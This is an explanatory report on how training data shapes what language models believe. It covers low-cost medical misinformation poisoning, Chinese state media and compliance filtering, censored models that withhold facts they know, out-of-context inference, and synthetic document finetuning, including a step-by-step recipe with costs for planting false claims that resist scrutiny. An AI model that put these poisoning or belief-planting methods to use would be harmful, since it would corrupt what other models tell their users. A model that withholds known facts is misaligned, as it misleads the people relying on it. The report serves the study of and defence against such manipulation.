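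Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers as then using less misinformation, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with misinformation about vaccines. This increased harmful content by 4.8%. The researchers needed 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The share seems tiny because it is measured against the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would account for about 0.075% of the Pile, and the planted articles would make up about 1.3% of the text on vaccines. This estimate is rough because documents differ in length and can cover several topics, but it suggests that the false claims appeared fairly often in the model's training text about vaccines.

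The harm was also more limited than some headlines implied. A 4.8% increase in harmful content is worrying in medicine, but it doesn't mean the whole model was compromised. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, but that figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on the original Pile. The researchers did not poison GPT-4 or Llama 2, although a summary by NYU Langone, their own institution, suggests they did. They estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

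The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on five medical benchmarks, probably because few of the questions concerned the false claims. Prompting and further training on instructions didn't fix the poisoned models. A developer who tested a truth filter only on such benchmarks could conclude that it had achieved nothing, even if it had corrected several dangerous answers.

Alber and colleagues had more success with a knowledge graph, a database of validated relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. Their software finds medical phrases in a model's answer and looks them up in the graph. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Its F1 score was 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%, so about one in five warnings was wrong.

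Checking claims against the graph avoids some of the circularity of an LLM judge, because the results don't depend on what a model learned from the web. The check also runs on consumer hardware. A developer could apply it to training documents, but precision would probably be lower, since false claims are rarer there than in the answers of poisoned models. The check can't assess claims about relationships missing from the graph, which is a particular problem for new treatments.

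### Later experiments with false statements

No one seems to have directly replicated the medical experiment, but other researchers have since trained models on false statements about other subjects. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining existing models on matched true and false claims in varying proportions. When at least half of the claims were false, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false. The changes came abruptly during training and carried over only partly to other languages. The models' commonsense reasoning got worse, but their scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, hardly changed.

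In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained two versions of each of eight models, using 1,000 statements for each chosen fact. One version was trained on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the other on true statements in the same positions. When tested directly, the models trained on falsehoods assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

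The researchers then tested whether the models would act on the false facts. In a game, each model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule matched its answers to one of eight cities. The answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. By this report's definition of belief, most of these models had not fully come to believe the false claims.

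The false training still reduced accuracy in the game for all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. For Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and more than half of the additional errors were cities that appeared in neither the true nor the false statement. Apparently, some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, which led the rule to pick a third city. Some facts also passed the direct test even though decisions based on them got worse. A developer who tests a filter only with direct questions could miss these effects.

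The control models also show how easily a developer could misread a general benchmark. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU after training on false statements about capitals. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than the version trained on true statements, a difference small enough to be chance, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

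Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text. These 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

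The models were then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Those trained on the false posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 answers after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. The models often repeated the story without the number 183. In another version of the experiment, misleading wording about arrests was enough to produce the claim even when the posts gave the correct figure, 24.

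A rewriter that corrected only the number would have missed much of the problem. To fix the rest, the judge would have to distinguish between being charged, being arrested and facing other legal action. This is harder than checking a figure, and a model could still learn the wrong story from a mostly accurate post.

Developers could also keep false claims in the training data and label them as false. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes finetuning models on false claims paired with corrections, with these pairs making up 5% to 10% of the tokens. Across four families of open models, it reports gains of 12 points on TruthfulQA and 30 points in rejecting misinformation, with little loss of other abilities. Unlike deletion, this method lets the model learn what people get wrong and why. It still requires a reliable judge to identify the false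 claims and write the corrections, and if the judge holds a common misconception, the model will learn to reject the truth.

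## State media and compliance rules in Chinese-language training data

A government that controls its country's media can spread one account of events across thousands of web pages, which developers collect along with the rest of the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process in Chinese. China also regulates what text developers may use to train public chatbots. Adding state media text to a corpus can move a model's answers away from the truth, and so can removing text to comply with the rules.

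### Finding coordinated text in a corpus

Waight and colleagues compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. One collection contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

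The comparison looked for shared sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the similarity of two texts is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second)

Two texts with 400 sequences each reach the threshold of 0.2 if they share 80 sequences. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that 94.8% of the pairs involved such copying.

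More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. The rate was close to this average for documents about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. By the same method, only 0.13% of the Chinese documents matched an article in Chinese Wikipedia.

Most matched pages share only some passages with a coordinated article, and many combine several unrelated items. A match therefore doesn't mean that a page is a reprint, and it doesn't show that the page is false either. Only 12.2% of matched pages came from a known government or Chinese news site. Others came from sites such as those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, because official phrases spread well beyond official sites. The count leaves out many pages, since the two collections hold only part of what the Chinese state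 writes or directs.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested five of the companies' models for memorised text. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data probably included such text, though the test can't measure how much.

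### Further training on state news

The causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They made three separate versions, using up to 64,000 Chinese documents. The first was trained on scripted news. The second was trained on other news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third was trained on random CulturaX pages, excluding any that resembled coordinated text.

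All three versions then had the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to China than that of a Llama 2 model without the extra Chinese text. A score of 50% would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

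The model and the training procedure were the same each time, so the differences between versions must come from the training text. These differences measure how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, but some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes, while the one trained on scripted news said no and called China a democracy.

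The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and favourable answers are not always less accurate. Another question was whether local elections in China are fair. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that they were, but added that candidates need government approval. The version trained on ordinary web pages, the text with the least state influence, gave a worse answer. It described China's electoral system as multi-party, which is misleading because the Communist Party controls the state.

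The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with simplified Chinese, and a smaller effect appeared in English. The researchers found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1. The effect shrank when they gave the instruction training in Chinese instead of English, so a developer's later training can partly offset what a model learned from state news.

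The 80% figure comes from Llama 2, which was trained on the state news at the end of its pretraining, when new text has the most influence, and had little other Chinese text in its training data to balance it. Commercial models are trained on state news mixed with far more text from other sources, so the figure is not an estimate for them.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by asking them political questions in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language from the judges. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

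With an LLM as the judge, the share for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party showed the same pattern. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have repeated the language comparison with newer models on their project website.

The audit shows that the answer changes with the language, but not that state media causes the difference. Chinese writers may be more favourable to China even when the state has no influence on the text, and a developer's later training may work differently in the two languages. Censorship could also produce the difference by removing criticism from the Chinese web, even if no scripted article entered the corpus.

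The researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all their results. That seems reasonable, since the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but nobody knows how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state control.

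### What China's rules require

Developers who offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 7 requires them to use training data from lawful sources and to take effective steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image, along with false and harmful information.

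The Interim Measures give no numbers. Those came in February 2024 with TC260-003, a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It sets out checks at several stages:

- Before collecting text from a source, the developer assesses the source's content. If more than 5% is illegal or harmful information, the developer must not collect from it. A second check after collection applies the same limit.
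- The developer filters the whole corpus with keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
- For the safety assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. In checks that also use keywords and classifiers, the sample is at least 10% of the corpus and at least 98% must pass.

An item fails if it contains any of 31 risks listed in an appendix.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, covers the same subjects as the technical document and largely keeps its approach. The Interim Measures remain the binding rules. The standard is recommended, so it isn't binding in itself, but it gives developers a benchmark for the safety assessment that regulators expect before a public launch.

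A sample of 4,000 can pass the final check with 160 failures (4%). If the sample reflects the whole corpus, one with 1 billion documents could pass with 40 million non-compliant ones. A corpus in which 0.1% of documents break the rules would almost certainly pass without any filtering.

The limit on sources can be much stricter, because if 6% of a news site's articles are prohibited, the developer cannot use the other 94% either. An independent newspaper that regularly covers banned subjects could easily exceed the limit, while a state newspaper would not. The rule could therefore make the remaining news less varied even on subjects that are not banned.

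### How a compliant corpus can be less true

Few of the 31 risks concern accuracy. The appendix lists content that seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream opinion as a risk for services with high safety needs, such as medical information. It also lists false and harmful information among the political risks. Most of the other entries concern subversion, separatism, discrimination, commercial misconduct and the rights of individuals. A judge that applies the list mainly decides whether a text is acceptable, so it may reject accurate texts.

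Suppose 100 pages describe the collapse of a dam. Forty give the correct number of deaths, and 60 repeat a false, lower official figure. Thirty of the accurate pages also blame the government in terms that break the rules. A filter that enforces those rules perfectly removes those 30 pages, leaving 10 accurate pages and 60 false ones, so the share with the correct figure falls from 40% to about 14%. The false pages all give the same number, which makes them coherent errors, and little in the data would lead a model to reject them.

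The same filter may improve answers on other subjects. If it removes fraudulent medical advice and invented rumours, a model could give truer answers about diabetes but less true ones about the dam. The model might then score higher on a general test of factual knowledge that has many medical questions and few political ones. The same could happen with any rule that mixes accuracy with acceptability, including one written for the Grok proposal.

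TC260-003 also sets targets for the finished model's answers. Developers need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They need at least 500 more that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A chatbot that refused every political question would fail the second test, so a compliant chatbot has to answer many of them acceptably.

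### Whether the facts are missing or withheld

When a Chinese model refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, its training data may have lacked the facts, or its developer may have trained it not to state them. Counting refusals can't distinguish between these causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere. But some of the answers it counted as refusals said only that the model didn't know the person.

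Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for facts that models have learned but don't normally state. They wrote questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. For 90 of the questions, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from an OpenAI model's answers and had a Google model check them. They then recorded whether each answer from a Chinese model stated, omitted or contradicted these facts.

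The researchers tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family in detail. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, gave 26% of the facts. A fact counted only if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it over ten answers. After the researchers trained this model to be honest, using examples unrelated to the sensitive subjects, it gave 73%.

The extra training contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. It may never have learned the remaining 27%, or it may have learned them but still left them out of its answers.

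When Casademunt and colleagues showed the models their own earlier answers as if another model had written them, the models also separated true answers from false ones nearly as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did. Other methods that required no retraining got three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5, to state more facts and fewer falsehoods. No method removed all the false answers.

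The researchers started with 960 questions and kept those on which the larger Qwen3 model was least accurate, so the results don't show how often Chinese models give false answers in general. They also preferred questions the model sometimes answered correctly to ones it always refused, which favours subjects it knows something about. The comparison supports the conclusion that these models withhold many facts, but it doesn't show what share of all censored facts the models know.

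Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the internal activity of four models, three of them from Chinese companies. When he suppressed a signal associated with politically sensitive questions, three of the four models gave accurate answers. The fourth often described the wrong historical event and invented 72% of its answers. Frank thinks this model stores the facts entangled with the censorship, but a model that had never learned the facts might also invent an event.

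Frank also followed one model family over three generations. Its refusals fell from 25% to zero, while its answers moved to the top of a scale measuring agreement with the Chinese government's account. Anyone counting only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. Limits on refusals, such as those in TC260-003, would encourage this kind of change, though Frank's experiment doesn't test what caused it.

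His measurements are rough. He used 32 prompts per condition, and a single LLM scored the answers. In a separate check, LLM judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. In an early trial with eight prompts, many models seemed to treat Chinese subjects differently, but most of these effects disappeared with 32 prompts.

In all the studies, the model had learned a good share of the sensitive facts tested but didn't state them. According to Casademunt and colleagues, Pan and Xu found that models from China refused sensitive questions more often than other models and gave shorter, less accurate answers. A shorter answer may leave out the disputed fact without saying anything false, and a user who doesn't already know the fact won't notice.

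### What the answers can't reveal about the filter

The withheld facts don't show that Chinese developers leave their training data unfiltered. A filter can remove most Chinese pages about Tiananmen but leave the English ones, and models can carry some facts from one language to another. Even within Chinese, a few missed pages may be enough for a model to learn a well-known fact. A model could therefore learn about the protests whether its training data went through a strict filter, a weak one or none.

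When a model lacks a fact, the cause is equally unclear. Censors may have deleted the pages before the developer collected its data, a quality filter may have removed them for unrelated reasons, or a small model may have failed to learn a fact that was in its training data. A slanted answer could come from state news in the corpus or from training in which people or other models rewarded the official account. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts, in both languages. But DeepSeek and OpenAI use different data and different training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

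The starting model may matter. Casademunt and colleagues also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It produced falsehoods on the sensitive subjects much less often than R1, possibly because Llama had not been censored.

### Removing, labelling or adding text

Filtering out a list of state websites would remove only a small part of the coordinated text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from known state media outlets in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. These outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share of CulturaX documents that matched coordinated text. The two datasets differ, but most of the gap probably arises because official language appears on so many other sites.

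Matching the text itself works better, but the developer needs the original scripts. Waight and colleagues had a collection built from years of newspaper archives, and few other countries' state media have been studied so closely. Removing every matched page would also discard much unrelated material, and up to 24% of the pages about some leaders and institutions. Much of that text is accurate, such as the date of a party congress. It also records what the government says, which a model needs to answer questions about Chinese policy.

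Removing the coordinated text might not change the answers much either. In the Llama experiment, even training on web pages without coordinated text made the model's answers more favourable to China. Part of that effect may come from learning Chinese at all, or from the criticism missing from Chinese websites, and a filter can't restore pages that censors have deleted.

A developer could instead keep the text and label its source. In the English articles that Li, Haider and colleagues examined, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia annexed it. With labels, a model could learn that each phrase belongs to one government's account. Nobody seems to have tested whether labelling state media has this effect. A developer can also only label text whose source it knows, so official phrases on a machine manufacturer's website would usually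 go unlabelled.

The label "state-controlled" describes who controls an outlet, not how accurate its reports are, so a developer who treated it as a measure of truth would downgrade some good reporting. The database that Li, Haider and colleagues used puts Al Jazeera in the same category as China's Xinhua. It also now classes the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, as state-controlled, after counting them as independent until 2025.

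The third remedy is to add independent text, which is hardest where it is most needed. State media supplies 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from state-controlled outlets. Removing them would leave a model with noticeably less text for learning the language. Chinese has plenty of text overall but too few uncensored accounts of particular events. A developer could translate reports from other languages or license archives from exiled and overseas newspapers, but in China the rules on training data could prohibit the reports that would correct the balance.

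In English FineWeb, state-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, because the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. State media as a whole still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so most of the English news a model trains on comes from elsewhere.

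Adding more viewpoints may make answers more balanced without making them truer. Li, Haider and colleagues tested this by giving models articles to read before answering, a method called retrieval, rather than by training them on the articles. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When the models read state media from all the countries claiming a territory, their answers varied less between languages than when they read only one country's media. But the answers based on mixed articles also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact.

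## Knowledge inferred from what remains, and facts planted by synthetic documents

During training, a model may infer a fact that no page states if hundreds of pages each contain a small piece of evidence for it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt (the context) when the model answers. It limits what a developer can achieve by deleting text, since a filter checks only the words on each page. Developers can also use it to plant a claim in a model, by writing thousands of documents that take the claim for granted and training the model on them.

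### A city that no document names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's models could identify a city from its position relative to other places. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos labels such as "City 50337" and finetuned GPT-3.5 on questions about them. One training example gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres, and another placed it north of Kinshasa. The examples gave only distances and directions, never a hidden city's name or country.

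One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Santiago. The distance from a second known city adds another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a model couldn't simply name a neighbour, and changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres. They compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, asking about both distance and direction in five phrasings. With a few comparisons between hidden cities, this made 5,045 examples per city.

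The finetuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. The researchers also asked them to pick a common local food from five options, four of which came from nearby countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. To do this well, a model has to connect the label to a country and the country to its food without writing out any reasoning first.

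The models probably did no geometry when they answered. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it did no better than the baseline. More likely, the models learned during training to treat "City 50337" as another name for Paris, because they already knew where Paris is and this made thousands of distances easier to predict. They could then apply everything else they knew about Paris to the label.

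This would also explain why the models answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even when the training data included distances to nearby cities in Turkey. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities for this reason, so the 56% doesn't apply to obscure places.

In another of their tasks, each training example showed the result of a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time. When the researchers asked about the bias, every model preferred the answer 80%, even those trained on the 70% coin. But the evidence had some effect, because models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use the difference to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

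GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The researchers still thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take far more complex reasoning. Ordinary training data also mixes the relevant evidence with much irrelevant text, though its variety might help models make the inference.

### Inferences about habits, periods and coincidences

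Other experiments have found that models make inferences about behaviour as well as facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early one, in which researchers trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the opposite direction, from behaviour to name. Models first trained on facts about fictional chatbots, then on examples of how one of them behaves. GPT-4o could use the facts to infer which chatbot had produced the examples, though not for every behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this, which again suggests that larger models infer more.

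A model can also draw inferences that extend far beyond the subject of its training text. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it belonged to the nineteenth century in other contexts too. A judge that checked the bird names one by one might find nothing wrong, since ornithologists of the period used them, but the model drew a wrong conclusion from the whole set.

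*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on five LLMs that sound inferences and hallucinations come from the same process, in which a model learns to associate concepts that occur together, whether or not they are related. Suppose everyone in a training set who lives in Lyon speaks French and happens to own a dog. If the model then learns that Marie lives in Lyon, it may conclude that she speaks French, which is likely, and that she owns a dog, which it has no good reason to believe.

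A filter can create such coincidences. If it removes most pages about Lyon but happens to keep the reports on a dog show, the model may learn something false about the people who live there, even if every remaining page is accurate.

### Which deleted facts a model can recover

A filter could delete every statement that the bridge opened in 1932 and still keep a report on its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in 1982, or an obituary of an engineer, born in 1902, who was 30 when it opened. A model could then work out the year, because other facts depend on it. A randomly chosen six-digit door code is unconnected to other facts, so once a filter has deleted every copy, a model can only guess, with one chance in a million of being right.

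Most facts lie somewhere in between. The general reason why a laboratory procedure works may follow from ordinary textbooks, while the exact settings that one group found by trial and error may not. The Ankara failure suggests that a model must also already give the right answer a substantial probability before it can infer a missing fact. Little-known facts may therefore be harder to infer, even when the remaining evidence points to them.

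Experiments suggest that small models infer little of what was filtered out of their training data. The Deep Ignorance models were still trained on ordinary biology, but they did about as well as guessing when they had to complete answers on the removed topics. Rathi and Radford's chatbots, trained without medicine, could not infer what causes botulism. But the largest of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a leading model can infer a real hazardous fact that was removed from its training data.

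Learning from scraps of text that a filter missed, as GPT-2 did with French, is easier than inferring facts that were removed, because the knowledge is still in the corpus. Filtering by token can remove these scraps, but it helps less with the anniversary report, in which no single word or phrase gives the opening year.

False claims can survive a filter in the same way. A filter that deletes every page claiming that people use only 10% of their brains may keep a review of a film whose hero unlocks the other 90%. The review makes sense only to readers who know the claim, even though it doesn't assert it, and enough such text could teach a model the misconception.

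### How synthetic documents plant a claim

Synthetic document finetuning uses text of this kind on purpose. An LLM writes a large set of documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, and another model trains on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, presented the method as a tool for AI safety, for example to overwrite a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Slocum and colleagues later used a version with these steps:

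1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. If cakes bake at 450°F, for instance, the description gives supporting background and the consequences for bakers.
2. An LLM lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them in full, then criticises and revises them.
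3. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every document, which the model reads but doesn't learn to predict, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They train a finished chatbot to predict the next token of this mixture, as in pretraining.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. Writing them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and would cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The model typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

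The researchers varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Consistency with the described world and direct support for the claim mattered much more than realism. Some first drafts contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and fixing these flaws alone helped far less than making the content clearer and more consistent.

It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. This weakens the hope that a model will on its own give less weight to falsehoods from disreputable websites. But the documents all agreed with each other, so the experiment didn't test whether a model favors a good source over a bad one when they conflict.

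The model used the claim more widely when the documents were more varied. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on many kinds of document, but it was much worse at applying the claim in related tasks. This may partly explain why Tian and Rizoiu's models, trained on plain statements about false capitals, chose those capitals when asked directly but seldom acted on them in a game.

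### How well planted claims survive scrutiny

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, usually one at a time. They compared their method with two quicker ones. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the link between a subject and a fact directly in the model's weights. AlphaEdit could replace one detail of a story, but the change rarely carried over to related tasks.

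Claims planted with synthetic documents were much harder to dislodge than claims given in a prompt. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. It repeated the planted claims only slightly less often than before. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The model often tried to convince Claude instead, citing supporting details from the invented world.

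Longer reasoning didn't consistently make a model drop the planted claims either. The researchers planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and extended its reasoning in different ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. The reasoning rarely departed from a position that appeared early in it.

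This is a reason to doubt that a reasoning model will find the errors in its own training. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training methods do not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge failed most often, such as the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Models used these claims less in practical tasks and were more likely to reject them under scrutiny. The researchers could partly predict which claims would fail by measuring, before planting each one, how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

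Implausible claims also needed more documents. In one case, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 different documents, repeated many times, instead of 40,000. Agreement with the planted claim fell from 80% to 50%. For more plausible claims, the smaller set worked as well as the large one.

### Whether the model still knows the truth

A model might repeat a planted claim and still represent it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used ordinary facts to train a simple classifier that separates true from false statements by the model's internal activity, then applied it to the planted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the classifier tended to label the planted claim true and the fact it replaced false, so training on false documents can apparently reverse any internal signal of truth the model has for a particular claim.

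The researchers then tried a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the model, and included in the test 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a new classifier on 59 of these 60 subjects to tell true from false and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject.

| Type of claim | Example | Could the classifier detect the planted falsehood? |
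|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

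The classifier failed on the plausible events, which are also the hardest kind of falsehood for a truth filter to spot. Its success on the others doesn't prove that the model internally represented them as false. The classifier may instead have detected a trace of the synthetic documents' style. For example, those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Critics of the method doubt that such beliefs are deeply held. One compared the models to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union, who could repeat what *Pravda* printed without believing it. A developer of the method replied that the chatbot adopts the claims even though the training text looks like web pages rather than a chatbot's answers. He added that a model told about the method could not tell which of its beliefs were planted.

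The later experiments support this reply only in part. Some models trained on synthetic documents alone could identify the false claim they had recently learned. Adding the marker and the ordinary web pages made this less common. Another researcher proposed a harder test, in which developers would plant 100 falsehoods, train the model to recognise 50 of them, and see whether it then recognised the rest. He expected the models in these experiments to fail the test by recognising the rest.

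### The false biology that didn't help

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that false documents would strengthen their weapons filter. They expected a model that had learned wrong answers to be even harder to retrain than a filtered model that only lacked the dangerous knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the unwanted biology in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and kept referring to school-level cell biology. They added these documents to the last phase of pretraining.

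The false documents made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, they brought no improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues had reported success with a similar idea. The models Wang and colleagues trained on false information about hazardous subjects almost always gave the false version, even when users tried to trick them into revealing what they had known before.

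O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. First, even false biology is full of biological vocabulary, and training on it may make a model better at using the clues in badly written exam questions. Second, they had Claude rewrite each paper separately, without an overall plan, so the false claims probably weren't consistent across documents.

The second explanation fits the other experiments well. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with a single described world was one of the things that mattered most, and they used 40,000 documents for each claim. In Deep Ignorance, the rewritten papers covered a whole field, and two papers on the same virus could contradict each other. Their errors were probably closer to what Krestnikov calls random errors than to coherent ones, and random errors don't give a model one wrong answer to learn.

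The two groups also measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a model gave the planted answer, while O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it picked the right one from four options that an examiner had written earlier. If the false documents named a wrong host for a virus that wasn't among the options, even a model that had fully learned the false claim would have to pick something else, and might well pick the correct answer. This may account for some of the missing effect, but it can't by itself explain why scores rose.

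The researchers also tried the idea on the small chatbots from *Safety Pretraining*, this time against harmful requests. Claude rewrote the harmful answers as incompetent answers that still complied with the requests. Training on these answers did not make the chatbots resist attacks either.

### What deletion and replacement leave in place

Deleting documents about a fact leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged, so a model may still infer the fact from the remaining text, or a search tool may supply it. If neither happens, the model may invent a fluent answer. A developer can't control what the model invents, but the training data won't contain a set of false documents supporting it.

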